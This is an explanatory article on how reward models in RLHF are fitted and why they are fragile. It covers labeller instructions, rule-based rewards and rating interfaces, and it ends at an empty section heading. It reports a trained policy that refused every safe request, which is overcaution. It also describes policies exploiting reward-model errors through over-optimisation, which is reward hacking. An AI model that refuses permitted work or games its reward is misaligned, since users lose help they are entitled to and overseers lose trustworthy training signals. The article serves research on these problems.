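# Reward-model fragility in RLHF: how human rankings, interface design and prompt distribution limit it, and what makes reward models more robust

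## What a reward model does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any prompt and response a single number as a score. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. For example, most readers can pick the better of two summaries, but few could specify a program that does so.

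Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces modern RLHF to experiments from 2017 in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. Work on language models began in 2019, and early uses included summarising text. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained this way. Training generates far more responses than people could read, so a reward model predicts how people would judge them, and the language model is trained on those predictions even when they are wrong.

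### The three steps

The version of RLHF that later work treats as standard comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train GPT-3, which only continued the text it was given, to follow instructions. They called the resulting model InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, to write and judge responses.

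Labellers first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could already answer questions fairly well, and it became the starting point for both the reward model and the final language model.

In the second step, the team built the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they had a labeller rank between four and nine sampled responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, each a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The team then took the model from the imitation step, removed the final layer, which turns its internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the model to output one number. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, partly to save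 computation and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

Training on rankings can easily make a reward model overfit, because the comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. In a ranking of K responses, each response appears in K−1 comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the comparisons for a prompt together as one training item, which also saved computation because the model processed each response only once.

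The third step used reinforcement learning to train the language model, called the policy, against the reward model. The policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. It responded to prompts from a further set of 31,000, and the reward model scored each response as a whole. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. These prompts had no human labels, so human judgement influenced the policy at this step only through the reward model's scores.

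Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that a team can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and fitting a new reward model to them. But most of their own comparisons came from models that had only been through the imitation step.

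### From comparisons to scores

A ranking records an order and nothing else. To get from an order to a number, RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, then for a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ the formula becomes

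$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73, and a gap of three points gives 0.95.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the labellers' actual choices come out as probable as possible. For a single comparison, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

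$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training averages this over all comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1.0, the predicted preference is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 (with natural logarithms). Had the labeller chosen the other response, the same scores would have implied a probability of 0.27 for that choice and a loss of 1.31.

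The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the reward model assigned to the outcome that did not happen. In the example, this is 0.27 when the labeller agrees with the scores and 0.73 when the labeller disagrees. An unexpected label therefore changes the scores more than an expected one, so a labeller's mistake on an easy comparison has an especially large effect.

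The formula also determines what a gap in score means. If 73% of labellers prefer one response to another, the loss is lowest when the preferred response scores about one point higher. The gap thus measures how reliably people pick a response rather than how much better it is, so a trivial improvement that every labeller notices will produce a wider gap than a large one they disagree about.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. If 100 is added to both scores in the example, they become 101.2 and 100.2, but the gap is still 1.0, the prediction 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. A score of 3 for a recipe and 1 for a piece of legal advice is therefore no reason to think the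 recipe is the better response. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero, but they used one constant for all prompts, which doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

An auditor can compare two policies' average scores on the same prompts, because any constant specific to a prompt cancels. Two common habits are not valid: comparing averages over different sets of prompts, and applying a universal cut-off, such as discarding every response that scores below zero.

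### Training against the score

A policy free to chase the score without limit can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training seeks the policy that maximises

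$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

The larger the number β, the more the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point in pursuit of a higher score. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (a word fragment) to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still means better responses. For their main model, they also mixed in ordinary next-word training on web text, which recovered much of the performance on public language benchmarks that the model had lost through RLHF.

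This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. The score can move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(r/β) multiplying π₀. That product is not yet a probability distribution, so the derivation divides it by its own sum over all responses, Z(x), and subtracts log Z(x) to compensate. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the normalised product, minus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

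$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the new probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels here too, because it multiplies every term by the same factor and the rescaling divides that factor out.

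If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by one point, then at β = 1 the odds of the higher-scoring response rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. The probabilities move from 50/50 to 73/27, the same split that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for labellers' preferences. At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the split becomes roughly 99.995/0.005, so the policy almost never produces a response that more than a quarter of labellers would have chosen.

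Now suppose the two responses are equally good and the one-point gap is a mistake. Stronger optimisation, meaning a lower β, magnifies this error exponentially. At β = 1 the policy mildly favours the higher-scored response. At β = 0.1 it writes that response almost every time, and even an error of a tenth of a point produces a 73/27 split.

The problem is worse for rare responses. If a response starts with a probability of one in a million and the reward model mistakenly scores it two points above everything else, its probability at β = 1 rises to about seven in a million, and users are unlikely to see it. At β = 0.1, its weight relative to other responses is multiplied by about 485 million, and it takes up 99.8% of the policy's output. The comparisons used to fit the reward model would almost certainly have contained nothing like it. Real training runs stop short of this solution, and PPO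 cannot reinforce a response that the policy never samples, so the arithmetic shows the direction in which optimization pushes the policy rather than predicting the result of any given run.

Best-of-n is a simpler method that uses the same scores. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The policy's parameters don't change, and n replaces β as the control on how strongly the scores are optimized. The best of four responses is probably decent, but drawing thousands creates many more chances of finding one whose score is high by mistake.

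### Fragility

To measure how much harm scoring errors do, researchers check the learned reward model against a gold reward, a score they treat as the truth for the experiment. Developers of real products have no gold reward. At best, they can collect fresh human judgements, which have errors of their own.

Fragility means that a reward model's scores depend on the labels, the tool used to collect them, and the prompts and responses its developers happened to sample. Changing any of these can change a response's score even though the response is the same.

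Labels come from particular people following particular instructions. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not any broader notion of human values. To see how much the choice of labeller mattered, they split their labellers into five groups, fitted reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of the choices of the others. The small drop is somewhat reassuring, but all five groups had come through the same hiring process and worked for the same team, so the test could not reveal a bias shared by the whole pool.

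The instrument is everything between the labeller and the recorded choice, including the wording of the question, the number of responses on the screen and the answers the labeller can choose from. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only a score for each response. If labellers tend to favour the response on the left, or the one that takes less effort to check, the formula has no separate term for that tendency, and any part of it that correlates with features of the text will end up in the scores.

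The loss constrains scores only through the prompts and responses that labellers compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate to all others. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from customers of OpenAI's API, and the responses came mostly from models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. The policy's responses change during reinforcement learning, so the reward model ends up scoring responses that are less and less like the ones it was trained on.

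At β = 0.1, a one-point reward error changes the exponent by the same amount whether it came from a vague instruction, a confusing screen or a type of response nobody had compared.

### Learned reward models in 2026

RLHF no longer dominates the training of language models after pretraining on web text. Developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a short program can check the final answer or run the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable wherever possible, because a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors the policy can exploit. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. Some tasks with right answers are also hard to check with a program, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement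 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the correctness of a proof as an example.

Developers therefore combine the two. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across 21 task environments, with a learned reward model used throughout and a final stage of RLHF alone. That reward model is generative: it is a language model that writes out an assessment, whereas InstructGPT's reward model output a single number. NVIDIA still trained it on human preferences, including head-to-head votes from users of the Arena website. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response and was trained on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss like the one above. Among closed models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data in the material for the later stages of training.

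Sources disagree on whether generative reward models are more robust. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies to argue that they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of exploitation, while Lambert notes that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a trade-off, and combines generative reward models with fixed rules and outcome reward models, another type of learned scorer. It reports that outcome reward models are steady and efficient to train with but easier for a policy to exploit through superficial patterns, while generative models resist this better but give noisier scores.

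*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the InstructGPT recipe. It drops reward models that output a single number, which require a large volume of human labelling. For tasks that a program cannot check, the policy itself grades responses using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its writing together. The method still uses a small, varied set of human annotations.

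## Writing the instructions for labellers

Labellers, whether paid workers or language models, need to be told what "better" means. If the instructions leave out a standard, labellers apply their own. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One response warns of diabetes or a brain tumour, another calmly recommends seeing a doctor, and a third says to relax and get more sleep. Labellers will choose differently depending on whether they care most about accuracy, referral to experts or calming the user. The label records their choice but not their reason, and the reward model has to fit one score to choices made for different reasons.

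### Loose and detailed instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, without trying to define either word. Labellers picked the more helpful and honest of two responses on helpfulness tasks, and the more harmful one on red-teaming tasks, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make the dataset as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one. In a later comparison of about 320 examples, researchers and labellers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspected that this sample was harder than most.

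The team told labellers that "lying isn't helpful", but labellers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, even though they could have found this out with a single click. The instruction didn't include a way to check whether a response was true, and the team had not expected much fact-checking.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task, trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. At first, labellers judged whether a response was "potentially harmful", but they could not tell from the text and had to guess how somebody would eventually use it. The team replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the response denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

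InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed even more often, at 77.3%. Comparing these figures with Anthropic's doesn't show whether InstructGPT's detailed instructions raised agreement, because the two projects used different prompts and labellers, and Anthropic measured labellers' agreement with researchers rather than with one another.

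### Which goal comes first

Instructions also need to establish which goal takes priority when goals conflict, as when a user asks for something dangerous. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that these two were what the team really cared about. Prioritising them in training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse, which the team left for later work.

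The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one used in the final test. Such a reward model can predict its own labels well and still push the policy towards responses that score poorly in that test. An auditor needs to know which order applied to each batch of labels, but developers don't always publish it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set the values of their models, found no stated order of priorities for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

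Anthropic did not ask labellers to trade helpfulness off against harmlessness, since each task concerned only one of them. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on data for one goal did much worse than chance on the other, so the proportions of the two datasets in effect decided which goal took priority. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. Anthropic also asked red-teamers to choose the more harmful response, so each choice moved the conversation in a worse direction. The resulting data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained less about how to handle a dangerous request well, and the team advised others to ask for the better response instead.

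### What fills the gaps

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI's labellers ranked responses to requests about self-harm, some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The choice makes sense if the labeller is picturing an American user, but a reward model fitted to such labels will tend to score the number highly wherever the user lives.

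A gap in the instructions can also affect which responses enter the data. In the same project, labellers sampled four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The instructions asked for a diverse set but did not say how often the set for a safe request should include a needless refusal as an example of a bad response. Only a third of those sets included one, so across the safety data refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The first policy trained on the result refused every safe request in the test set, even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The team fixed this by adding a refusal as a poor response for every safe request and retraining the reward model.

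Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much discretion labellers have. They had GPT-4o judge which of two responses, if either, better fitted each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the principles are in consensus and the labeller has nothing left to decide. If two principles favour different responses, the labeller has to choose between them. If no principle favours either response, the labeller has no guidance. Principles conflicted in between 15% and 20% of pairs in two publicly available safety datasets.

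Where the principles agreed, labellers went against them in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the labellers had never seen the 21 principles. Some of the disagreement may also come from GPT-4o's mistakes or from considerations missing from the list. GPT-4o itself went against the principles in less than 1% of cases, as expected, because the test compared it with its own judgements.

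When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, labellers usually sided with rejecting conspiracy theories or cruelty, and rarely with being helpful or protecting free speech. Reward models can learn such priorities even if nobody wrote them down. Two that the team fitted to the data learned much of the labellers' ordering, though they reversed 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles.

### From a vague instruction to a scoring rule

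Mu and colleagues give a simplified scoring rule for responses to requests that a model should refuse. A short apology with a statement of inability scores 7. Each fault, such as a judgemental tone, subtracts one point, and any disallowed content reduces the score to 1.

The same pattern can repair the hotline case. Suppose the instruction is "choose the more supportive response", and a person whose location is unknown describes wanting to harm themselves and asks how. OpenAI's policy for such requests is to acknowledge the person's emotional state and decline to give methods. A rule could then read:

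- Start at 7.
- Take off one point if the response ignores the person's feelings, one if it criticises them, and one if the only help it offers is tied to a single country.
- Give 1 if the response describes a method, whatever else it contains.

| Response | Faults | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the distress, declines, and offers to find a crisis line where the person lives | None | 7 |
| Acknowledges the distress and declines, but gives only a US number | Help tied to one country | 6 |
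| Scolds the person and gives only a US number | All three | 4 |
| Sympathises warmly, then describes a method | Disallowed content | 1 |

Under the vague instruction, a labeller in the United States could reasonably rank the response scored 6 above the one scored 7, and a labeller who judged by tone might rank the 1 above the 4. The rule determines the order in both cases. The standard Bradley–Terry loss uses only the order of these scores, so the drop from 4 to 1 counts no more than the drop from 7 to 6. The scores mainly help labellers apply the rule in the same way.

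Writing the rule also forces the writer to settle questions that the vague version left open, such as whether scolding should lower the score as much as a wrong phone number. If the list grew to six faults, a clumsy refusal could tie with a response that describes a method, so the rule would need a minimum score of 2 for any response without disallowed content. Labellers will still meet cases that the writer didn't anticipate. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of sampled labels to find gaps in the instructions. They had to explain even the word "diverse" with concrete examples.

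### When the policy changes

A stored comparison doesn't record which rule the labeller applied. Suppose a developer decides that self-harm requests should now get a sympathetic refusal instead of a curt one. Labels that rank the curt refusal first are now wrong, but labels that rank any refusal above disallowed content are still correct. The dataset doesn't show which labels are which, so people have to reread the responses or collect new comparisons. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives this problem as one reason for moving routine safety judgements out of the human labels.

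Mu and colleagues' method, rule-based rewards, starts with a written policy that sorts requests by type and assigns each type a kind of response. For example, a request for criminal advice gets a brief refusal, while a request to classify a hateful text gets an ordinary answer. The team then broke the desired behaviour into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language".

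Rules rank responses by which combination of propositions is true of them. When the policy calls for refusal, an apologetic refusal without judgemental language is ideal, a judgemental refusal ranks lower, and a response that complies with the request ranks lowest.

For each proposition, a language model grader reads the prompt and response and answers yes or no. The method uses the probability of "yes" as the value φᵢ. Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest model used as grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the smallest judged 43.8% correctly.

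The method then adds a weighted sum of these numbers to the score r from a reward model fitted only to helpfulness comparisons:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

To choose the weights w, the team had a language model write four responses to each prompt: one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. Whenever the rules rank response a above response b, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

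The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. If an ideal refusal totals 2.0 and a judgemental one 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and fitting can reduce it by making the weight on "judgemental" more negative. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. After a policy change, the team edits the rules and refits the weights. A new proposition still needs its own grader instructions and some hand-labelled examples to test them.

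Mu and colleagues compared three policies using researchers who did not know which policy had written each response. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it, so a policy needs a high value on both to get a high F1.

| Safety training | Avoids unsafe content | Avoids needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
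| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards clearly beat human labels on F1, but their 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only policy is close to noise, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the helpfulness-only policy avoided unsafe content only 69% of the time, against 96% for rule-based rewards and 99.8% for human labels. F1 treats unsafe responses and needless refusals as equally serious, so a developer who considers one dangerous response worse than many needless refusals would pick the policy trained on human labels.

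The human labellers in this comparison had detailed guidelines and several months of practice on similar prompts, so vague instructions don't adequately explain the needless refusals. Mu and colleagues point to information lost when labellers turn instructions into comparisons and a reward model is trained on those comparisons. Rule-based rewards avoid those steps, but they require behaviour that can be broken into propositions a grader can judge. A good essay is harder to break down this way, and OpenAI leaves qualities such as coherence to human preferences. Relying on a grader also reduces human supervision and can amplify the grader's biases.

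### Whether more detail helps

More guidance can make labels worse, at least when a language model does the labelling. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score responses under instructions of varying detail, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of preferences, without a separate reward model. The model's average score across several benchmarks was 34.0 before this training and 41.5 after it when the labeller had minimal instructions for scoring pairs of responses. The average was 41.3 with general guidelines, 41.2 with a request for explanations added, and 40.3 with fine-grained, task-specific guidelines.

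He et al. suggest that a checklist narrows what the judge considers. But language models also wrote the fine-grained guidelines, so the guidelines' quality may explain the result. The result also doesn't carry over easily to people, because a large language model already has a broad sense of what a good response looks like, whereas a newly hired labeller can't know what a particular developer wants.

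*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used much more detailed instructions, with a separate specification for every pair. A language model drafted a list of the qualities a user would want in the response and a guideline for judging the pair, and noted how objective and how controversial the choice was. For the most trusted part of the data, labellers corrected these drafts before using them. The protocol also required labellers to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but to make the final judgement themselves. The best resulting reward model beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks. The project also used 26 million pairs and several rounds of filtering, so it is unclear from this result how much the specifications contributed.

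The two studies are compatible if the results depend on who checks the guidance and how much of it a judge must apply at once. Mu and colleagues found that language models did better when answering single narrow questions than when rating a response against a whole policy. Explicit criteria don't remove disagreement. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students wrote criteria for each example and then labelled it independently. The project discarded 23% of examples because the criteria were invalid and a further 15% because the preferences conflicted.

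### What labellers are for

How much to tell labellers depends on why their judgement counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of why it does. On the extension account, labellers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. On the evidence account, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. On the authority account, they represent the public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

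| Account | Wording that fits | Where Coyne would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response best fits company policy? | Tone and style |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | A medication dose |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | Quoting offensive lyrics |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | Whether to take a side in a political controversy |

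If labellers stand in for the designers, they need detailed rules and worked examples, and the designers may overrule their judgements. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), an open project that collected conversations and ratings, took this approach when it told contributors to judge replies by the guidelines, not their personal beliefs. If labellers are there to exercise authority, the same coaching defeats the purpose by removing their independence. For factual questions, which fall between these two cases, labellers need tools and sources, but the instructions should not supply the answer.

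Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classifies Anthropic's 2022 data as evidence. He argues that many instructions don't make clear which account applies. InstructGPT's labellers were told to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to apply OpenAI's standard, their own or the community's. If labellers apply different standards, the reward model learns a blend of answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain low agreement between labellers, but he offers no experiment and calls for research on how instructions change their judgements.

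His advice is to split the task and give each quality its own instructions. Two recent projects show how this can be done. To learn when people want a model to use what it remembers about them, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked labellers for an overall preference, with instructions that did not present more personalisation as desirable. For a search assistant, *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) had labellers first score each response against fixed requirements, including factual grounding and safety, then compare the responses as a whole.

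Splitting the task doesn't settle how much each part should count in the final reward. Coyne acknowledges this but argues that a single overall label already weights the parts implicitly. He thinks the designers still have to decide whether the weights should come from their own judgement, from evidence or from the public.

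## Choosing the question and designing the screen

However clear the instructions, the screen limits what labellers can record. If it has only two buttons, the dataset entry is the same whether a labeller thinks the first response is far better, thinks it is barely better, or picks it by guessing. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that researchers often treat the interface as an implementation detail, even though it affects the quality of the feedback they collect.

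### Forms of judgement

| Form | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Which response the labeller prefers | How much better it is, and whether either is any good |
| Choice with "tie" and "can't tell" | Also whether the labeller saw a difference | The size of any difference |
| Ranking of several | An order over all the responses | The distances between them, and any inconsistency in the labeller's preferences |
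| Rating of each response | A level of quality for each response | Differences smaller than one step on the scale |
| Strength of preference | Roughly how large the difference is | Whether either response is any good |

Developers should treat "tie" and "can't tell" differently in training. A tie is evidence that the two scores should be close, so a developer can count it as half a win for each response. For a score gap d, the loss becomes −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), which is lowest when d is zero. "Can't tell" gives no information about quality, so the developer should drop it. If the screen lacks these options, labellers have to pick a winner in both cases. They add noise if they guess at random, and if they pick the longer response, the reward model learns to score longer responses higher.

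Ranking several responses yields many comparisons from one reading, but it can hide inconsistent preferences. A labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot record this in a ranked list. Separate comparisons would reveal the cycle, which may mean that the labeller was careless or applied a different standard to each pair.

Ratings can show that both responses to a prompt are poor. In principle, they can also place responses to different prompts on one scale. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't do this, because adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. A shared scale works only if labellers apply a consistent standard, and one may give a 5 where another gives a 6.

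The standard Bradley–Terry loss ignores strength of preference. A developer can include it by subtracting a margin m from the score gap inside the loss, with a larger m for "much better" than for "slightly better". If the preferred response scores 1.0 higher than the other, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, and training pushes the two scores further apart. The gap then depends on how strongly people prefer the response as well as how reliably they pick it.

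### Ratings against rankings

A response rated 6 ought to beat one rated 4 when a labeller compares them directly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked whether it does. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, direct choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. They then turned the ratings into preferences and compared these with the direct choices. Across 500 pairs judged by people, the two forms disagreed 59.4% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its results table shows that figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model that did the same task.)

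Most of the disagreement came from ties. One form produced a tie and the other a winner in 45.0% of all pairs, while the two forms gave opposite winners in 14.2%. Ties were more common with ratings (40.8%) than with direct choices (30.9%), and pairs with inconsistent labels tended to be closer in quality.

The form of the question may not explain all of this disagreement, because people disagree even when the form stays the same. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's direct choices with the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the direct choices by the same rule gives 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the form altered the labels about as much as changing the person did. People also contradict their own earlier answers, so isolating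 the effect of the form would require the same labellers to answer repeatedly in each form.

The form of feedback also affected which model looked better in evaluation. The team fitted one reward model to ratings and another to direct choices, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from people. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and people compared the chosen responses with those from an OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate against DaVinci-003, compared with choosing an Alpaca response at random.

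| Reward model fitted to | Gain when people chose directly | Gain when people gave ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The reward model fitted to direct choices had a large advantage when people judged by direct choice. When they gave ratings instead, the model fitted to ratings was ahead by only 0.7 points, which is too little to favour either. An auditor who sees a large gain under one form of judgement should therefore ask for a sample under the other. The result doesn't establish that direct choices make better training data, because the model fitted to them had no advantage when people gave ratings.

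### The wording of the question

The question labellers are asked can change what they judge, even when the two buttons and the pair on the screen stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a grid world, a simple game in which a vehicle moves between squares. Participants first learned how the game awarded points, then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

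There are two natural ways to judge such a clip. Partial return is the number of points the vehicle collects during the clip. Regret is the number of points it gives up by not playing as well as possible. Suppose each move costs 1 point, a coin is worth 1 and the destination is worth 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the destination, and two clips show three moves each:

- In clip A, it drives straight towards the destination. It collects −3 points and has two moves left.
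- In clip B, it drives directly away and picks up a coin. It collects −2 points and has eight moves left.

Clip B wins by one point on partial return, but clip A wins by five on regret. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. The vehicle can still reach 45 after clip A, so clip A's regret is 0. The best it can reach after clip B is −2 − 8 + 50 = 40, so clip B's regret is 5.

RLHF algorithms usually assume that people judge clips by partial return. If labellers actually judge by regret, the algorithm will treat a preference for clip A as evidence that A collected more points, and the reward model will be wrong even though the labeller made no mistake. Researchers usually respond by looking for a formula that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried three ways of making people's answers fit the existing formula.

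First, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it. This could not work in a real project because it requires knowing the true reward, which the developer is trying to learn. Second, they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities. Third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether each change moved people's answers towards the intended quantity, compared with a control group.

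| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Training people to use regret did not transfer to a second grid world with different rules and graphics. The researchers suspect fatigue, because these participants reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. The control group's answers were also close to those regret would give, which left less room for improvement.

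A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The researchers again asked one group about better decision-making, to encourage regret. They asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. Neither question significantly shifted answers towards its target, and the new one significantly shifted them towards regret. A developer who rewrites a question therefore needs to test how the new wording changes people's answers, because it may not have the intended effect.

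Answers that fit a preference formula more closely usually led to better reward functions, but not always. People who learned to calculate partial return gave answers that matched that formula more closely than the control group's, yet the reward functions fitted to their answers performed worse. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns.

The size of the effects is uncertain because the groups that received training or a new question had only 9 or 10 people each, and because the statistical tests treated comparisons as independent, although one person's answers tend to resemble one another. The distinction between partial return and regret also largely disappears when a labeller judges a single complete chatbot response. It matters more for agents that work through many steps, where a labeller may see only part of the job.

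### What labellers believe about the model

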